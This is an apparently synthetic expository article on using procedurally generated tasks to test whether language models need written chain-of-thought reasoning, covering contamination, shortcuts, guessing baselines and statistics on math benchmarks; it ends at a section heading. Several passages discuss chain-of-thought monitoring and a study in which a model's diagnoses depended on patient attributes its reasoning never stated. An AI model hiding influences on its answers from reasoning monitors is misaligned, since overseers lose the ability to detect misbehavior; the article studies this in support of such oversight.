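# Procedurally generated tasks as a check that a language model needs its written reasoning

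## What a generated task must rule out, and how one is built

Most current language models can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT) or written reasoning, before they commit to a final answer. This helps because a model does a fixed amount of computation for each token (a word or piece of a word), and it can use partial results it has already written to compute every later token. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, the evaluation organization METR compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad for sequential memory and planning. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that one pass through the network can run a fixed series of operations but cannot easily choose each operation based on the previous result, or stop once some condition holds. Theorems limit what a model can do without writing on a few tasks, such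 as computing products of permutations, but researchers have to rely on experiments for the rest.

A task needs written reasoning, for a given model, if the model cannot reach the answer without it. This property, called necessity, is stronger than usefulness. AI developers care about it because they read chains of thought to catch misbehavior, and steps a model could have skipped are weaker evidence of how it reached its answer.

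Procedurally generated tasks can test such claims. A program, called the generator, draws a problem (an instance) at random, computes the correct answer and prints the problem as text. The model then gets a problem that, ideally, nobody has written down before.

The evidence that a model needs its written reasoning is usually a comparison of two accuracies. A model might score 95% when it writes out its reasoning and 12% when it has to answer immediately, which is its no-CoT accuracy. For this gap to show that the written steps did work the network could not do silently, the 12% must measure what the model can compute without writing, and the 95% must come from the computation the task's designers intended.

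Recall and shortcuts inflate no-CoT accuracy, the score a model gets when it answers without written reasoning. Contamination, the presence of test problems or their answers in the training data, lets a model answer from memory. A shortcut, a rule that often gives the right answer while skipping the intended steps, works even without a stored answer. Either can lead a reader to conclude wrongly that the task never needed written reasoning, or that the model carries out several steps inside the network without writing them (latent reasoning). The effect can be large. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, hid the question from twelve models and showed them only the answer options. Every model scored well above random, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on grade-school science. On a set of graduate-level questions, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5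 Haiku and Command-R, answering without reasoning, did about as well without the question as with it. Their no-CoT accuracy may have measured little besides their skill at inferring the answer from the options.

A poor test can instead lower no-CoT accuracy, which makes the evidence that a model needs its written reasoning look stronger than it is. A model told to answer immediately may be working in a format it rarely saw in training, and a different prompt might recover some of the lost accuracy. Long answers cause a different problem. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) counts about 12 tokens per move, which makes 3,060 tokens for eight disks and 12,276 for ten. A model with a small output limit fails on the longer puzzle however well it reasons. If the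 limit is large enough, the model writes out the moves one after another even when the prompt demands only the answer, so the "no-CoT" condition still includes written steps. *BeyondBench* addresses the output limit by cutting n by a fifth, repeatedly if necessary, until the estimated length fits within 85% of the model's limit.

The high number may also be misleading. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) describes solutions to science problems in which a model lists candidate answers and correctly checks each against the stated conditions. Every line can pass inspection even though the model never does the derivation the benchmark is meant to test. A model may also have memorized a worked solution that it can reproduce line by line, but be unable to state the last line without writing the others first. It would then need the written steps only to recall the answer.

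### The parts of a generator

Srivastava and colleagues write the generator for a task τ as a function G_τ(θ, r). It takes parameters θ, such as the length of a list, and a random seed r, and returns one instance of the task. The same pair always gives the same instance, so another laboratory can rebuild a test set exactly. A new seed gives a new random instance.

The parameter sampler chooses the size and content of each instance. Its probabilities make up the sampling distribution, which is the source of most problems with generated tasks. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025), a library of more than 100 generators, sorts the parameters into three kinds. Difficulty parameters set quantities such as the number of nodes in a graph, structural parameters set properties such as the depth of a proof, and stylistic parameters change names and number formats without, in principle,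 affecting difficulty.

A solver computes the correct answer from the sampled structure before any text is generated. An error in the solver penalizes exactly those models that do the computation. For *DecisionPivot* (Zhuang, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that make quick decisions inside larger AI systems, an author who had not read the generator wrote a second solver for each of 13 task families. The two solvers agreed on all 600 answers in each family. A puzzle can also have several solutions, in which case Srivastava and colleagues enumerate them all and accept any.

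Some generators also reject candidates. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) builds problems in defeasible reasoning, where a conclusion holds only until a stronger counterargument defeats it. Its program proposes a set of rules and arguments, checks that the set contains the kind of conflict the task calls for, uses a symbolic engine to compute which claims stand, and discards any candidate that fails. This keeps out malformed problems, but it also changes the sampling distribution, and a property that helps a candidate survive may correlate with its answer. Such correlations can arise even without filtering, as in random logic problems, where simple counts help predict the labels.

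A text template turns the structure into words. The *DecisionPivot* generator varies the wording and invents the entities, so a model has to judge, for example, whether a "Lumrov Mini-404 by Melzim" meets a buyer's conditions.

The last part is a filter against overlap with training data. Zhuang and colleagues removed 3,016 items (8.5%) from the public test sets that accompany their generated tasks because they found those items in the training files of their own 27-billion-parameter models. For other developers' models, they could only note whether the public documentation named a source. This difference matters somewhat because they rank their own models on the same benchmark. The survey *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that outsiders seldom have access to full training data, and that exact matching of word sequences often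 misses real overlaps.

### Fresh instances, novel symbols, held-out ranges

Fresh instances keep a model from recalling a specific problem. Srivastava and colleagues calculate that if a task has more than 10¹⁵ possible instances and a training corpus contains fewer than 10¹² problems, the chance that a newly drawn instance is already in the corpus is below one in a thousand. But their figure of 10¹⁵ counts pairs of parameters and seeds, and different seeds can produce the same problem, so there may be fewer distinct problems. For their Boolean satisfiability puzzles, which ask for true-or-false values that meet a list of conditions, they claim only more than 10¹² instances, and at that size the same calculation no longer gives a useful limit. Stojanovski and colleagues make the stronger claim that no two instances from their library are identical, which cannot be literally true of small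 settings. One of their experiments starts by having a model spell three-letter words backward, and the alphabet allows only 17,576 strings of that length.

Fresh instances do not rule out familiarity with the type of problem. Nwadike and colleagues distinguish test-data contamination, where the model has seen the test items or near-copies, from task contamination, where it has seen many examples of the same task. A model that has seen ten thousand school-math questions can complete the next by habit, whereas it may have to work out the answer if it has seen only three. A public generator makes it easy to train a model on many examples of a task. Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, with their generator's verdicts as the reward, and its complete-task success on held-out instances rose from 20.4% to 53.3%.

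Srivastava and colleagues regard learning general strategies from similar problems as genuine learning, which their benchmark is meant to measure. That is a fair answer for a test of ability, but it settles less for a test of whether a model needs written reasoning, because training on a task could also teach the model to give the answer directly, without written reasoning.

Invented names keep a model from relying on what it has stored about real ones, since no training text gives the price of a Lumrov Mini-404. But renaming leaves a problem's structure unchanged, so any shortcut that depends on the number of rules or the position of an item works just as well. A model that knows the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi can also apply it however the pegs are labeled. Strange strings may also split into awkward tokens and make a problem harder to read, which could lower accuracy even though the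 reasoning required is the same.

Held-out ranges are parameter values, such as lengths or sizes, that the researcher keeps out of training and uses only for testing. They prevent a model from relying on a stored table of results or a rule that works only for sizes it has seen. Holding values out requires control over the training data, and with a commercial model the researcher can only pick values that are probably rare. Training may still improve performance on held-out values, since the training gains of Deveci and colleagues extended to task configurations and levels that the model had never trained on. Moving to larger values also changes how hard the problem is. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* therefore lists stable complexity among the requirements for a benchmark that changes over time, because if the new problems are harder, a fall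 in accuracy is not evidence of earlier memorization.

### Ten labels and a random map

A hypothetical task, analyzed here by arithmetic alone, has ten labels and a map f that sends each label to one of the ten. The prompt lists f in full and names a starting label x. The question is which label results from applying f to x four times. The task appears to require four look-ups in a row, with a 10% chance of a lucky guess.

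Suppose the generator draws f as a random permutation, so that no two labels share a target. Every label then lies on a cycle, and the cycle through x is equally likely to have any length from 1 to 10. Four steps lead back to x when that length is 1, 2 or 4. A model that always answers “x”, without using f, is therefore right 30% of the time. A researcher who expected 10% from guessing might well report this as latent reasoning.

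Suppose instead that the generator picks each target independently, which makes f an unrestricted random function. The chance that x first returns to itself after one step is 0.1, after two steps 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and after four steps 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.0504. These add up to about 24%. The second leak is that any given label has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of not appearing in the list of targets, and a model can rule out such a label by scanning the list, because the answer must be some label's target.

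If f is a single cycle through all ten labels, four steps from x cannot end on x, its successor or its predecessor. A guesser who excludes these three labels is right one time in seven, about 14%, which is still more than one in ten.

Held-out step counts make matters stranger. The table gives the share of instances on which “x” is correct.

| How the generator draws f | 4 steps | 10 steps | 12 steps |
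|---|---|---|---|
| Random permutation | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Unrestricted random function | 24% | 22% | 33% |
| Single cycle of ten labels | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If a researcher trains on four-step permutation problems and tests on twelve-step ones, the test problems are longer but easier to guess. The single cycle has another weakness besides the one in the ten-step column. With fixed label names, it allows only 3,628,800 distinct instances (9! cycles times ten starting labels). A training set could contain them all, so the single cycle also needs novel symbols. Randomness alone does not remove shortcuts, so the designer has to work out the simplest good guess for each sampling distribution.

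### The standard checks

Researchers have settled on a handful of checks for this purpose:

- Score trivial predictors, such as always giving the commonest answer or going by the length of the text.
- Give the model partial input, for instance the options without the question, and count how often it is still right.
- Draw the same task from a second sampling distribution and see whether accuracy survives the change.
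- Search the training data for the test instances and close variants, and drop the matches.
- Report accuracy with and without written steps against the guessing baseline, the best accuracy available without the intended steps, which can exceed one divided by the number of answers.

Trivial predictors can quickly expose a bad test. Zhuang and colleagues cite a rule that ignores the content and still scores 73.0% on LLMBar, a public two-option test. Their own generated tasks are much harder to predict this way. On one with five options, where chance is 20.0%, a predictor that sees only the options scores 21.3%. But a task can pass such checks and still have a shortcut that counting words wouldn't reveal. One of the generated tasks is to decide whether a software tool call is valid, and a rule that checks only the schema, the formal description of the arguments a tool accepts, gets 91.7% of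 the items right.

*DecisionPivot* also groups its items into contrasts, which are near-identical cases with different correct answers. In one pair, the limit for price plus shipping is 500.84 Swedish kronor, and changing the shipping fee moves the total from 500.83 to 500.85. A model that always answers yes gets half of such items right but never gets both items in a pair right. Pairing is less effective against a more accurate rule, because a rule that gets 91.7% of the items right must get both right in at least 83% of the pairs.

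Balepur and colleagues had models answer grade-school science questions from the options alone and guess the missing question. When the models answered correctly, their guess matched the hidden question 83% of the time, against 9% when they answered incorrectly. Balepur and colleagues conclude that success without the question is not always a flaw, since inferring a missing question takes skill. This is a good point about ability, but how a model finds the answer matters less in an argument that it needs its written reasoning, because any answer it can reach from the options alone raises the guessing baseline. They also warn that their scores are a lower bound, which better prompts may raise. The auditing toolkit *BenchMarker* (2026) makes the check routine, with one prompt that has a model answer from the options and guess the missing question, and another that has a judge model compare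 the guess with the original.

Redrawing items with new seeds keeps the same sampling distribution. Zhuang and colleagues generated 4,200 fresh items after their first evaluations and found the ranking of 34 decision models almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of 0.994. They say that this tests stability within the same generator designs. In the ten-label task, new seeds would leave the 30% in place, but switching from permutations to single cycles would expose it.

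Each model has to be tested both with and without written steps. On the *DecisionPivot* task of deciding whether a set of fixed software versions will install together, the chat model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with reasoning turned off, got both members of a pair right 13.3% of the time. Perplexity Decider, a specialized model that answers in a single pass, scored 94.7%. The two models were tested through different interfaces, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a researcher who had tested only DeepSeek-V4-Pro could easily have concluded that the task was impossible without written steps.

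A gain in accuracy might also come from the extra tokens rather than the content of the steps. In 2023, *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* replaced the chain of thought with a row of periods and found that the periods gave no gain in accuracy. That result covers only models of that time, so the control needs repeating on each new generation.

### A threshold for necessity

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) define the chain of thought as necessary for a target answer if the model, without it, gives that answer with a probability below 0.01. To measure this, they begin the model's reply with the words “The final answer is:” and read off the probabilities that it assigns to the answer choices. This prevents the model from writing reasoning steps before it answers, whereas a model that is merely asked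 to be brief might still write some.

The definition concerns one answer to one prompt, and it suits tasks with many possible answers. On the ten-label task, a model that guesses evenly gives the correct label a probability of 0.1, ten times the threshold of 0.01. The probability can fall below the threshold only if the model is confidently wrong. A model that always answers "x" on random permutations is confidently wrong on the 70% of instances where another label is correct, and the definition would count all of those as cases of necessity. Bürger and colleagues want to exclude only the narrower possibility that the model had already settled on the target answer and wrote the steps afterward to justify it. The threshold works for that purpose, but it is weaker evidence that no other prompt could elicit the answer without written steps.

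Necessity also doesn't mean that the written steps reveal every influence on the answer. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) makes this point formally. If the chain of thought is necessary, it carries information about the output beyond what the prompt contains. A monitor needs this extra information, but the information may be unrelated to the property the monitor is meant to detect.

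Bürger and colleagues found such gaps in practice. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, diagnose thyroid disease from patient records, and compared its answers with and without a given attribute in the record. If a diagnosis appears in 50% of runs with the attribute and 40% without, at least a fifth of the diagnoses made with the attribute must depend on it. By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers for which written reasoning was necessary, and a field about the drug thyroxine influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never mentioned either influence.

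The model may have used the written steps to work through the laboratory values, then silently added the patient's sex at the end. To test this, the researchers took reasoning written without the attribute, stopped it where the model had settled on an answer, and then inserted the attribute. This reproduced about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore seems to have passed through the written reasoning without being stated in it, at least in this model and on this task.

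## Mathematics benchmarks with new numbers

Researchers have argued over how much language models rely on recall when they do grade-school arithmetic. GSM8K, which OpenAI released in 2021, is a set of about 8,800 word problems that need only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. By June 2024 the top models scored above 95%, but some of their answers may have come from memory, because the 1,319 test questions and their worked solutions are public. Researchers can check for this by asking similar questions that no model has seen.

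### New problems written by hand

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had human annotators write the 1,205 problems of GSM1k without help from any language model. Comparing results on GSM1k and GSM8K works only if the two sets are equally hard, so most of the effort went into matching their difficulty. Each annotator saw three GSM8K problems and wrote another with a required number of steps. Other annotators then solved the new problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. This step removed 689 of 2,108 candidates. The remaining problems had slightly larger answers than those in GSM8K. Models make more mistakes with large numbers, so the researchers dropped more problems until the sizes of the answers roughly matched.

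Annotators shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected by chance. Other annotators solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8K, scored about the same on both sets, though models that weak at arithmetic would do badly on any version.

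Accuracy on the new problems fell by up to 8 percentage points. Nearly every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The strongest models of the time, from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Recall explained only a small part of the scores. Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't describe current ones.

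A drop on new problems doesn't prove that a model has memorized the old ones. Zhang and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions, since a model usually assigns a higher probability to text it has seen in training. This probability had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the size of the drop. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops, although it assigned the test questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models assigned them a high probability, but their scores barely dropped, even though their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data. The researchers suggest that developers may also have trained on problems similar to the benchmark, or picked whichever version of a model scored best on it. Either practice could inflate a GSM8K score without the model memorizing any test answers.

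### One template, many instances

Writing problems by hand is slow, and once a test set is public, models can train on it. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) turned each of 100 GSM8K test questions into a template with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 test sets of 100 questions.

In one of the original questions, Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings for her nephew. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys, and the question is how many balls were in the tube. The answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14. The template replaces these details with variables and requires the four quantities to add up to the total. The last column of the table shows one possible draw, made up for illustration.

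| Part of the question | Original | Allowed values | One possible draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Sophie | a list of names | Maya |
| Relative | nephew | nephew, cousin, brother | cousin |
| Building blocks | 31 | 5 to 99 | 47 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 99 | 86 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 99 | 58 |
| Total | 62 | 100 to 499 | 328 |
| Bouncy balls (the answer) | 14 | 85 to 199 | 137 |

Every combination of blocks, animals, rings and balls within these ranges gives an allowed total, so the template has 95 × 95 × 95 × 115, or about 99 million, sets of numbers. A new draw is therefore very unlikely to appear in any training data. A model that had stored the answer "14" would always be wrong, because the answer is never below 85. A real weakness of templates is that a model that had stored the worked solution could still solve every version by putting in the new numbers. Zhang and colleagues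 argue for handwritten problems on the related ground that changing the numbers in existing questions covers only a tiny part of the space of possible problems.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested more than 20 models, each prompted with eight worked examples and told to write out its steps. Accuracy fell the most for Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1, by 9.2 points, while Gemma2-9b lost 6.2 and Phi-3-medium 4.8. Among the stronger models of 2024, o1-preview lost 2.2 points and GPT-4o only 0.3.

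They also changed the names and the numbers separately. This comparison is useful because a memorized answer is still correct after a name changes but not after a number does. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the scores on the 100 original questions in the second column.

| Model | Original | New names | New numbers | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 88.6 | 83.1 | 79.1 |
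| Phi-3-medium | 89.0 | 91.8 | 89.0 | 82.5 |
| Phi-3-small | 89.0 | 88.4 | 83.7 | 83.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 82.1 |
| Mathstral-7b | 80.0 | 81.0 | 77.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 74.6 |

Changing only the names barely lowered scores, and changing the numbers usually lowered them somewhat, as expected if models were recalling answers. But Phi-3-medium scored exactly the same with new numbers as on the original questions, and its score fell only when the names changed too. Simple recall of answers can't explain that, since new numbers alone should have made the stored answers useless.

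Beyond recall, Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesize that current models cannot do genuine logical reasoning and instead imitate the reasoning steps in their training data. The drops in accuracy support this hypothesis only if they are larger than chance would produce and come from the newness of the problems rather than their difficulty. Critics have questioned whether either condition holds.

### How much of a drop is chance

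If a model answers each problem correctly with probability p, its score on n independent problems has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). At 90% accuracy on 100 problems, this is √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. A fall from 90% to 86% is only 1.3 standard errors, even if the 86% is exact. If the 86% also comes from 100 separate problems, the standard error of the difference is about 4.6 points, so a 4-point drop on its own is weak evidence of a real difference in accuracy.

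The scores reported by Mirzadeh and colleagues show this noise. They report that Phi-3-medium dropped 4.8 points from an original accuracy of 87.3%, which was apparently measured on a larger set of GSM8K questions. The same model scored 89.0% on the 100 questions behind the templates, which would make the drop 6.5 points. Llama3-8b-instruct lost 1.3 points by one baseline and gained 0.6 by the other.

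The simplest remedy is to use more problems. GSM1k and the GSM8K test set each have over a thousand, so at 90% accuracy the standard error of the difference between them is about 1.2 points. A 4-point drop would be hard to attribute to chance.

Pairing old and new problems gives a more precise estimate from a small set. When both problems come from the same template, the researcher can compare results template by template, and templates whose result didn't change add almost no noise. If five templates go from right to wrong and one goes from wrong to right, the drop is again 4 points, but its standard error is now about 2.4 points, roughly half of what two separate sets would give. This pairing is possible with resampled templates but not with handwritten problems like those in GSM1k.

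Drawing more versions of each template gives a more precise estimate of a model's accuracy on the resampled questions, but not on the originals. Fifty draws from each of 100 templates give 5,000 questions, enough to estimate the model's average accuracy on the resampled versions to within about half a point. Each template has only one original question, so if the model has a 90% chance of answering each original correctly, the standard error of its original score is 3 points, no matter how many new versions it answers. The only way to reduce that error is to write more templates.

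Chance also explains the spread in scores that Mirzadeh and colleagues found noteworthy. Gemma2-9b's accuracy varied by more than 12 points between its best and worst of the 50 test sets, and Phi-3.5-mini's by about 15. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a statistical critique of the work published in ICLR Blogposts, points out that such variation is expected from any model that sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes. At Gemma2-9b's average accuracy of 79.1%, the test scores would have a standard deviation of 4.1 points if the questions were independent, and the observed figure was 3.0. The highest and lowest of 50 draws from a bell curve typically lie 4.5 standard deviations apart, which is 13.5 points at the observed standard deviation.

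The critique then tests each model's drop separately. Only three of the 25 models (Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2) did significantly worse on the resampled questions at the 5% level, and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. With 25 tests at that level, one or two would be significant by chance. Because most models had moved in the same direction, the critique also tested seven models from different families together and found weak evidence of a general decline. The two-sided p-value was 0.047 using the largest model from each family and 0.078 using the smallest.

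These tests were not paired because the answers to individual questions were not available. A later re-evaluation, *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026), took the difficulty of each question into account and found a significant effect for 8 of 20 models. The effect is therefore real for some models, but the claim that all models decline is too strong.

### Harder numbers and ambiguous questions

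A significant drop can still come from harder arithmetic. In the toy template, the original answer of 14 and the original total of 62 both lie outside the allowed ranges, so the template can't produce the question it came from. Every draw has a three-digit total, and most draws involve more carrying than the original. Mirzadeh and colleagues say that they chose ranges close to those of GSM8K, that the original values met all the conditions of each template, and that models keep their arithmetic accuracy over the wider ranges. The printed template doesn't fit the first two claims well, though it may be a simplified illustration.

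The ICLR Blogposts critique estimates how much such ranges could lower accuracy. It measured how often two small models add numbers correctly as the number of digits grows, and applied the results to the three operations in the toy template. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimated chance of getting all three right was 82.1% with the published ranges and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original values. This 4.5-point difference is close to the model's full 5.9-point drop on GSM-Symbolic. For Llama3-8b-instruct, which is better at addition, the figures were 98.2% and 99.0%, and its accuracy hardly dropped on the benchmark.

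That is an extrapolation from one template, and from bare sums instead of word problems. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* supports it with the main dataset, where the integers are systematically larger than in the original questions. The larger integers explain part or all of the drop for several of the models that had seemed to decline. According to the paper, only two of the 20 models seem to rely purely on learned patterns. Zhang and colleagues had avoided the same issue in GSM1k by discarding questions until the answer sizes matched.

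Conditions in a template can also unintentionally skew which numbers are drawn. In another GSM-Symbolic template, a cook peels between 4 and 15 pieces of food a minute and sautés them in batches of 20 to 50, in steps of 5. The total must be a multiple of 10 between 60 and 200, and divisible by both the peeling rate and the batch size, so that the answer is a whole number. No total meets these conditions when the peeling rate is 11 or 13, so those rates never appear, and 7 and 14 appear with only a few totals. The questions are still correct, but their numbers are less varied and rounder than the list of allowed values suggests.

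Adding two clauses to the questions lowered Gemma2-9b's accuracy from 79.1% to 41.8%, and GPT-4o's from 94.9% to 88.0%. Mirzadeh and colleagues see this as a sign of pattern matching. But extra clauses usually require extra calculations, so even a model that understood every question perfectly would make more mistakes.

GSM-Symbolic reports its largest drops in accuracy on GSM-NoOp, a set of questions with an added clause that should not change the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The intended answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8b subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy on the set fell by 17.5 points for o1-preview and by 65.7 for Phi-3-mini. These drops are far larger than sampling error would explain, and the statistical critique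 agrees that every model did significantly worse.

The accuracy drops on GSM-NoOp may occur because some of the added clauses are not truly irrelevant. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a 2026 replication, used Claude Opus 4.6 to write new clauses because the original GSM-NoOp questions are not public. On the unfiltered questions, accuracy fell about as much for GPT-4o and two newer models as it had for the models in the original work. GPT-5.5 then kept only the 117 of 945 clauses that it judged truly irrelevant. The rejected clauses included a remark that some of a basketball player's baskets had been reclassified as two-pointers, which a reader might reasonably take into account. On the remaining questions, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, none distinguishable from zero.

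This is good evidence that ambiguity, more than weak reasoning, caused much of the drop in the replication. It is weaker evidence about the original questions, which may have been better or worse. At 95% accuracy, a score on 117 questions has a standard error of 2 points, so a small real effect could remain. The choice of judge also matters, since Claude Opus, which had written the clauses, kept 36% of them while GPT-5.5 kept 12%, and the two agreed only modestly on individual cases.

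### Harder draws and newer models

Random draws may also miss the instances on which a model fails. *LPDS* (Mondorf, Bell and colleagues, 2026) searches each template for difficult instances. It measures difficulty by how far the model's internal activations when responding to an instance are from its activations when responding to versions it answered correctly. The search changes one name or number at a time, keeps the 16 most difficult versions found so far, and repeats this for 15 rounds.

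On GSM-Symbolic templates, Llama-3.2-3B scored 9.7 points lower than on the original questions with random draws, and 17.6 points lower with the search. Qwen-2.5-72B lost 2.2 points with random draws and 9.0 with the search. The most robust model, Llama-3.1-70B, lost only 2.3 points with the search. The paper is from May 2026, but its models (Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4) all came out in 2024, so its results provide little evidence about newer ones.

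A search for failures will find some in any model that makes mistakes. After six rounds, Llama-3.1-8B answered none of the 16 retained versions correctly on the median template. By then the search may have scored 1,536 versions, and a model that failed on only 2% of them would have failed on about 31, more than the 16 retained. Versions of medium difficulty also led mostly to small arithmetic errors. The search shows that a model which usually solves a template can still fail on some numbers, which matters for reliability but doesn't show that the model had memorized the original question.

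For newer models, the best evidence on resampled questions comes from *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, the replication that also re-examined the irrelevant clauses. It tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on ten versions of each of the 100 templates. It describes the benchmark as saturated and concludes that the observations from 2024 no longer hold for the strongest models. This fits the earlier results, in which GPT-4o and o1-mini lost less than a point.

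New numbers have thus become too easy a test for strong models, and some researchers have also changed the rules. *MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) takes calculations from GSM8K solutions and alters what they mean. The plus sign might stand for multiplication, or every result might have 5 added to it, so that 123 + 10 comes to 138. A random seed picks the calculation and the details of the rule. A memorized result is then usually wrong, but some rules leave some results unchanged. The test's guessing baseline is therefore about 20%, which is the score of a model that ignores the rule and does ordinary arithmetic.

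Without examples or a statement of the rule, GPT-5 had no way of knowing what had changed, and it scored 19.8%. When the prompt stated the rule, it scored 83.7%, and adding 512 examples raised the score to 96.4%. With the examples alone, it scored 87.2%. It couldn't have reached these higher scores by recalling familiar sums. Given 64 examples and no stated rule, the older Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.7%, but the version trained for mathematics scored 20.4%, no better than ordinary arithmetic would. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign that the mathematical training had made the model more rigid.

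### Completing half a question

The evidence for recall from GSM1k and GSM-Symbolic is a fall in accuracy, which can have many causes. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for recall more directly. They gave a model the first 60% of a question from MATH-500, a public set of 500 competition problems, and asked it to continue the text. A model that has never seen the question may guess roughly how it continues, but is unlikely to reproduce the exact wording and numbers.

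Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in 2024, was given only the first 60% of each question. It reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions and gave the correct answer to 53.6%. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta, completed 3.8% and correctly answered 2.4%. The Llama result roughly indicates how many endings a model can guess from predictable wording.

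As a second control, Wu and colleagues repeated the test on LiveMathBench, a set of problems compiled after Qwen2.5's release, and the Qwen model completed none of the questions. This rules out the explanation that the model is just good at guessing how mathematics problems continue, unless the newer problems are much less predictable. However, a model may have learned from a question without being able to recite it, so a low completion rate does not show that a benchmark is free of contamination.

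Recall on this scale mattered because a surprising claim about training rested largon results from Qwen models on MATH-500. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, a program rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind of response more likely. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by about 21 points, compared with about 29 for rewards based on the right answer. They also reported that such rewards often failed to help models from other families, including Llama.

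Wu and colleagues wrote a generator called RandomCalculation to test whether the effect persisted without contamination. It combines random numbers into arithmetic expressions that take one to twenty steps to evaluate, and computes the exact answers. The expressions did not exist when Qwen2.5 was trained. On MATH-500, both correct and random rewards improved the Qwen model. On RandomCalculation, only correct rewards steadily improved the model, raising its performance beyond its original limits. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewards for wrong answers made the model worse.

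These results suggest that random rewards taught the model no mathematics and mainly made it better at recalling what it already knew about the test. Shao and colleagues had proposed that random rewards strengthen habits the model already has, such as writing code as part of its reasoning. The two explanations are compatible, since recalling a familiar solution can also be such a habit.

RandomCalculation is newer than MATH-500, but it also differs in content. It contains only bare arithmetic, while MATH-500 covers algebra, geometry and other topics in ordinary language. Even if a model had seen neither set before, a habit such as setting up problems in code might help it with competition problems but be of little use for long calculations. MATH-500 questions with new numbers would make a closer comparison, because the topics and wording would stay the same. The completion test does not depend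 on this comparison, and its results alone make these Qwen models' gains on MATH-500 hard to trust.

### Fresh problems and the need for written steps

Nearly all the scores on new problems in these studies come from models that wrote out their reasoning. The GSM1k prompts contained five worked examples, and the GSM-Symbolic prompts contained eight. A model that does equally well on old and new problems doesn't depend on having seen a problem before, but it may still be able to reach the answer without writing out its reasoning.

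The toy template illustrates the missing measurement. Someone who sees only the total number of toys can do little better than guess a likely number of bouncy balls, and would be right about 1% of the time. A model that scored 95% on fresh draws with written steps and 60% when it had to answer at once would pass any test for recall of the original question, but it would not need its written reasoning on most draws. If its accuracy when answering at once were instead close to 1%, there would be a much stronger case that it needs the written reasoning, provided that other prompts for an immediate answer gave the same result.

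## Random logic problems whose labels can be guessed

A model can't recall the answers to freshly generated problems, but it can still learn to guess them from regularities in how the generator draws the problems. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* with SimpleLogic, a family of small deduction problems. They trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to label each problem true or false. Used this way, BERT gives each label in one pass, without writing any reasoning, so all of its scores are no-CoT accuracies.

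Two years earlier, *Transformers as Soft Reasoners over Language* (2020) had reported training similar models to emulate reasoning with rules stated in English. Some researchers took high accuracy on fresh problems as evidence that such models could learn to reason reliably. Zhang and colleagues also got high accuracy, but found that it depended on the sampler that generated the problems.

### Facts, rules and a query

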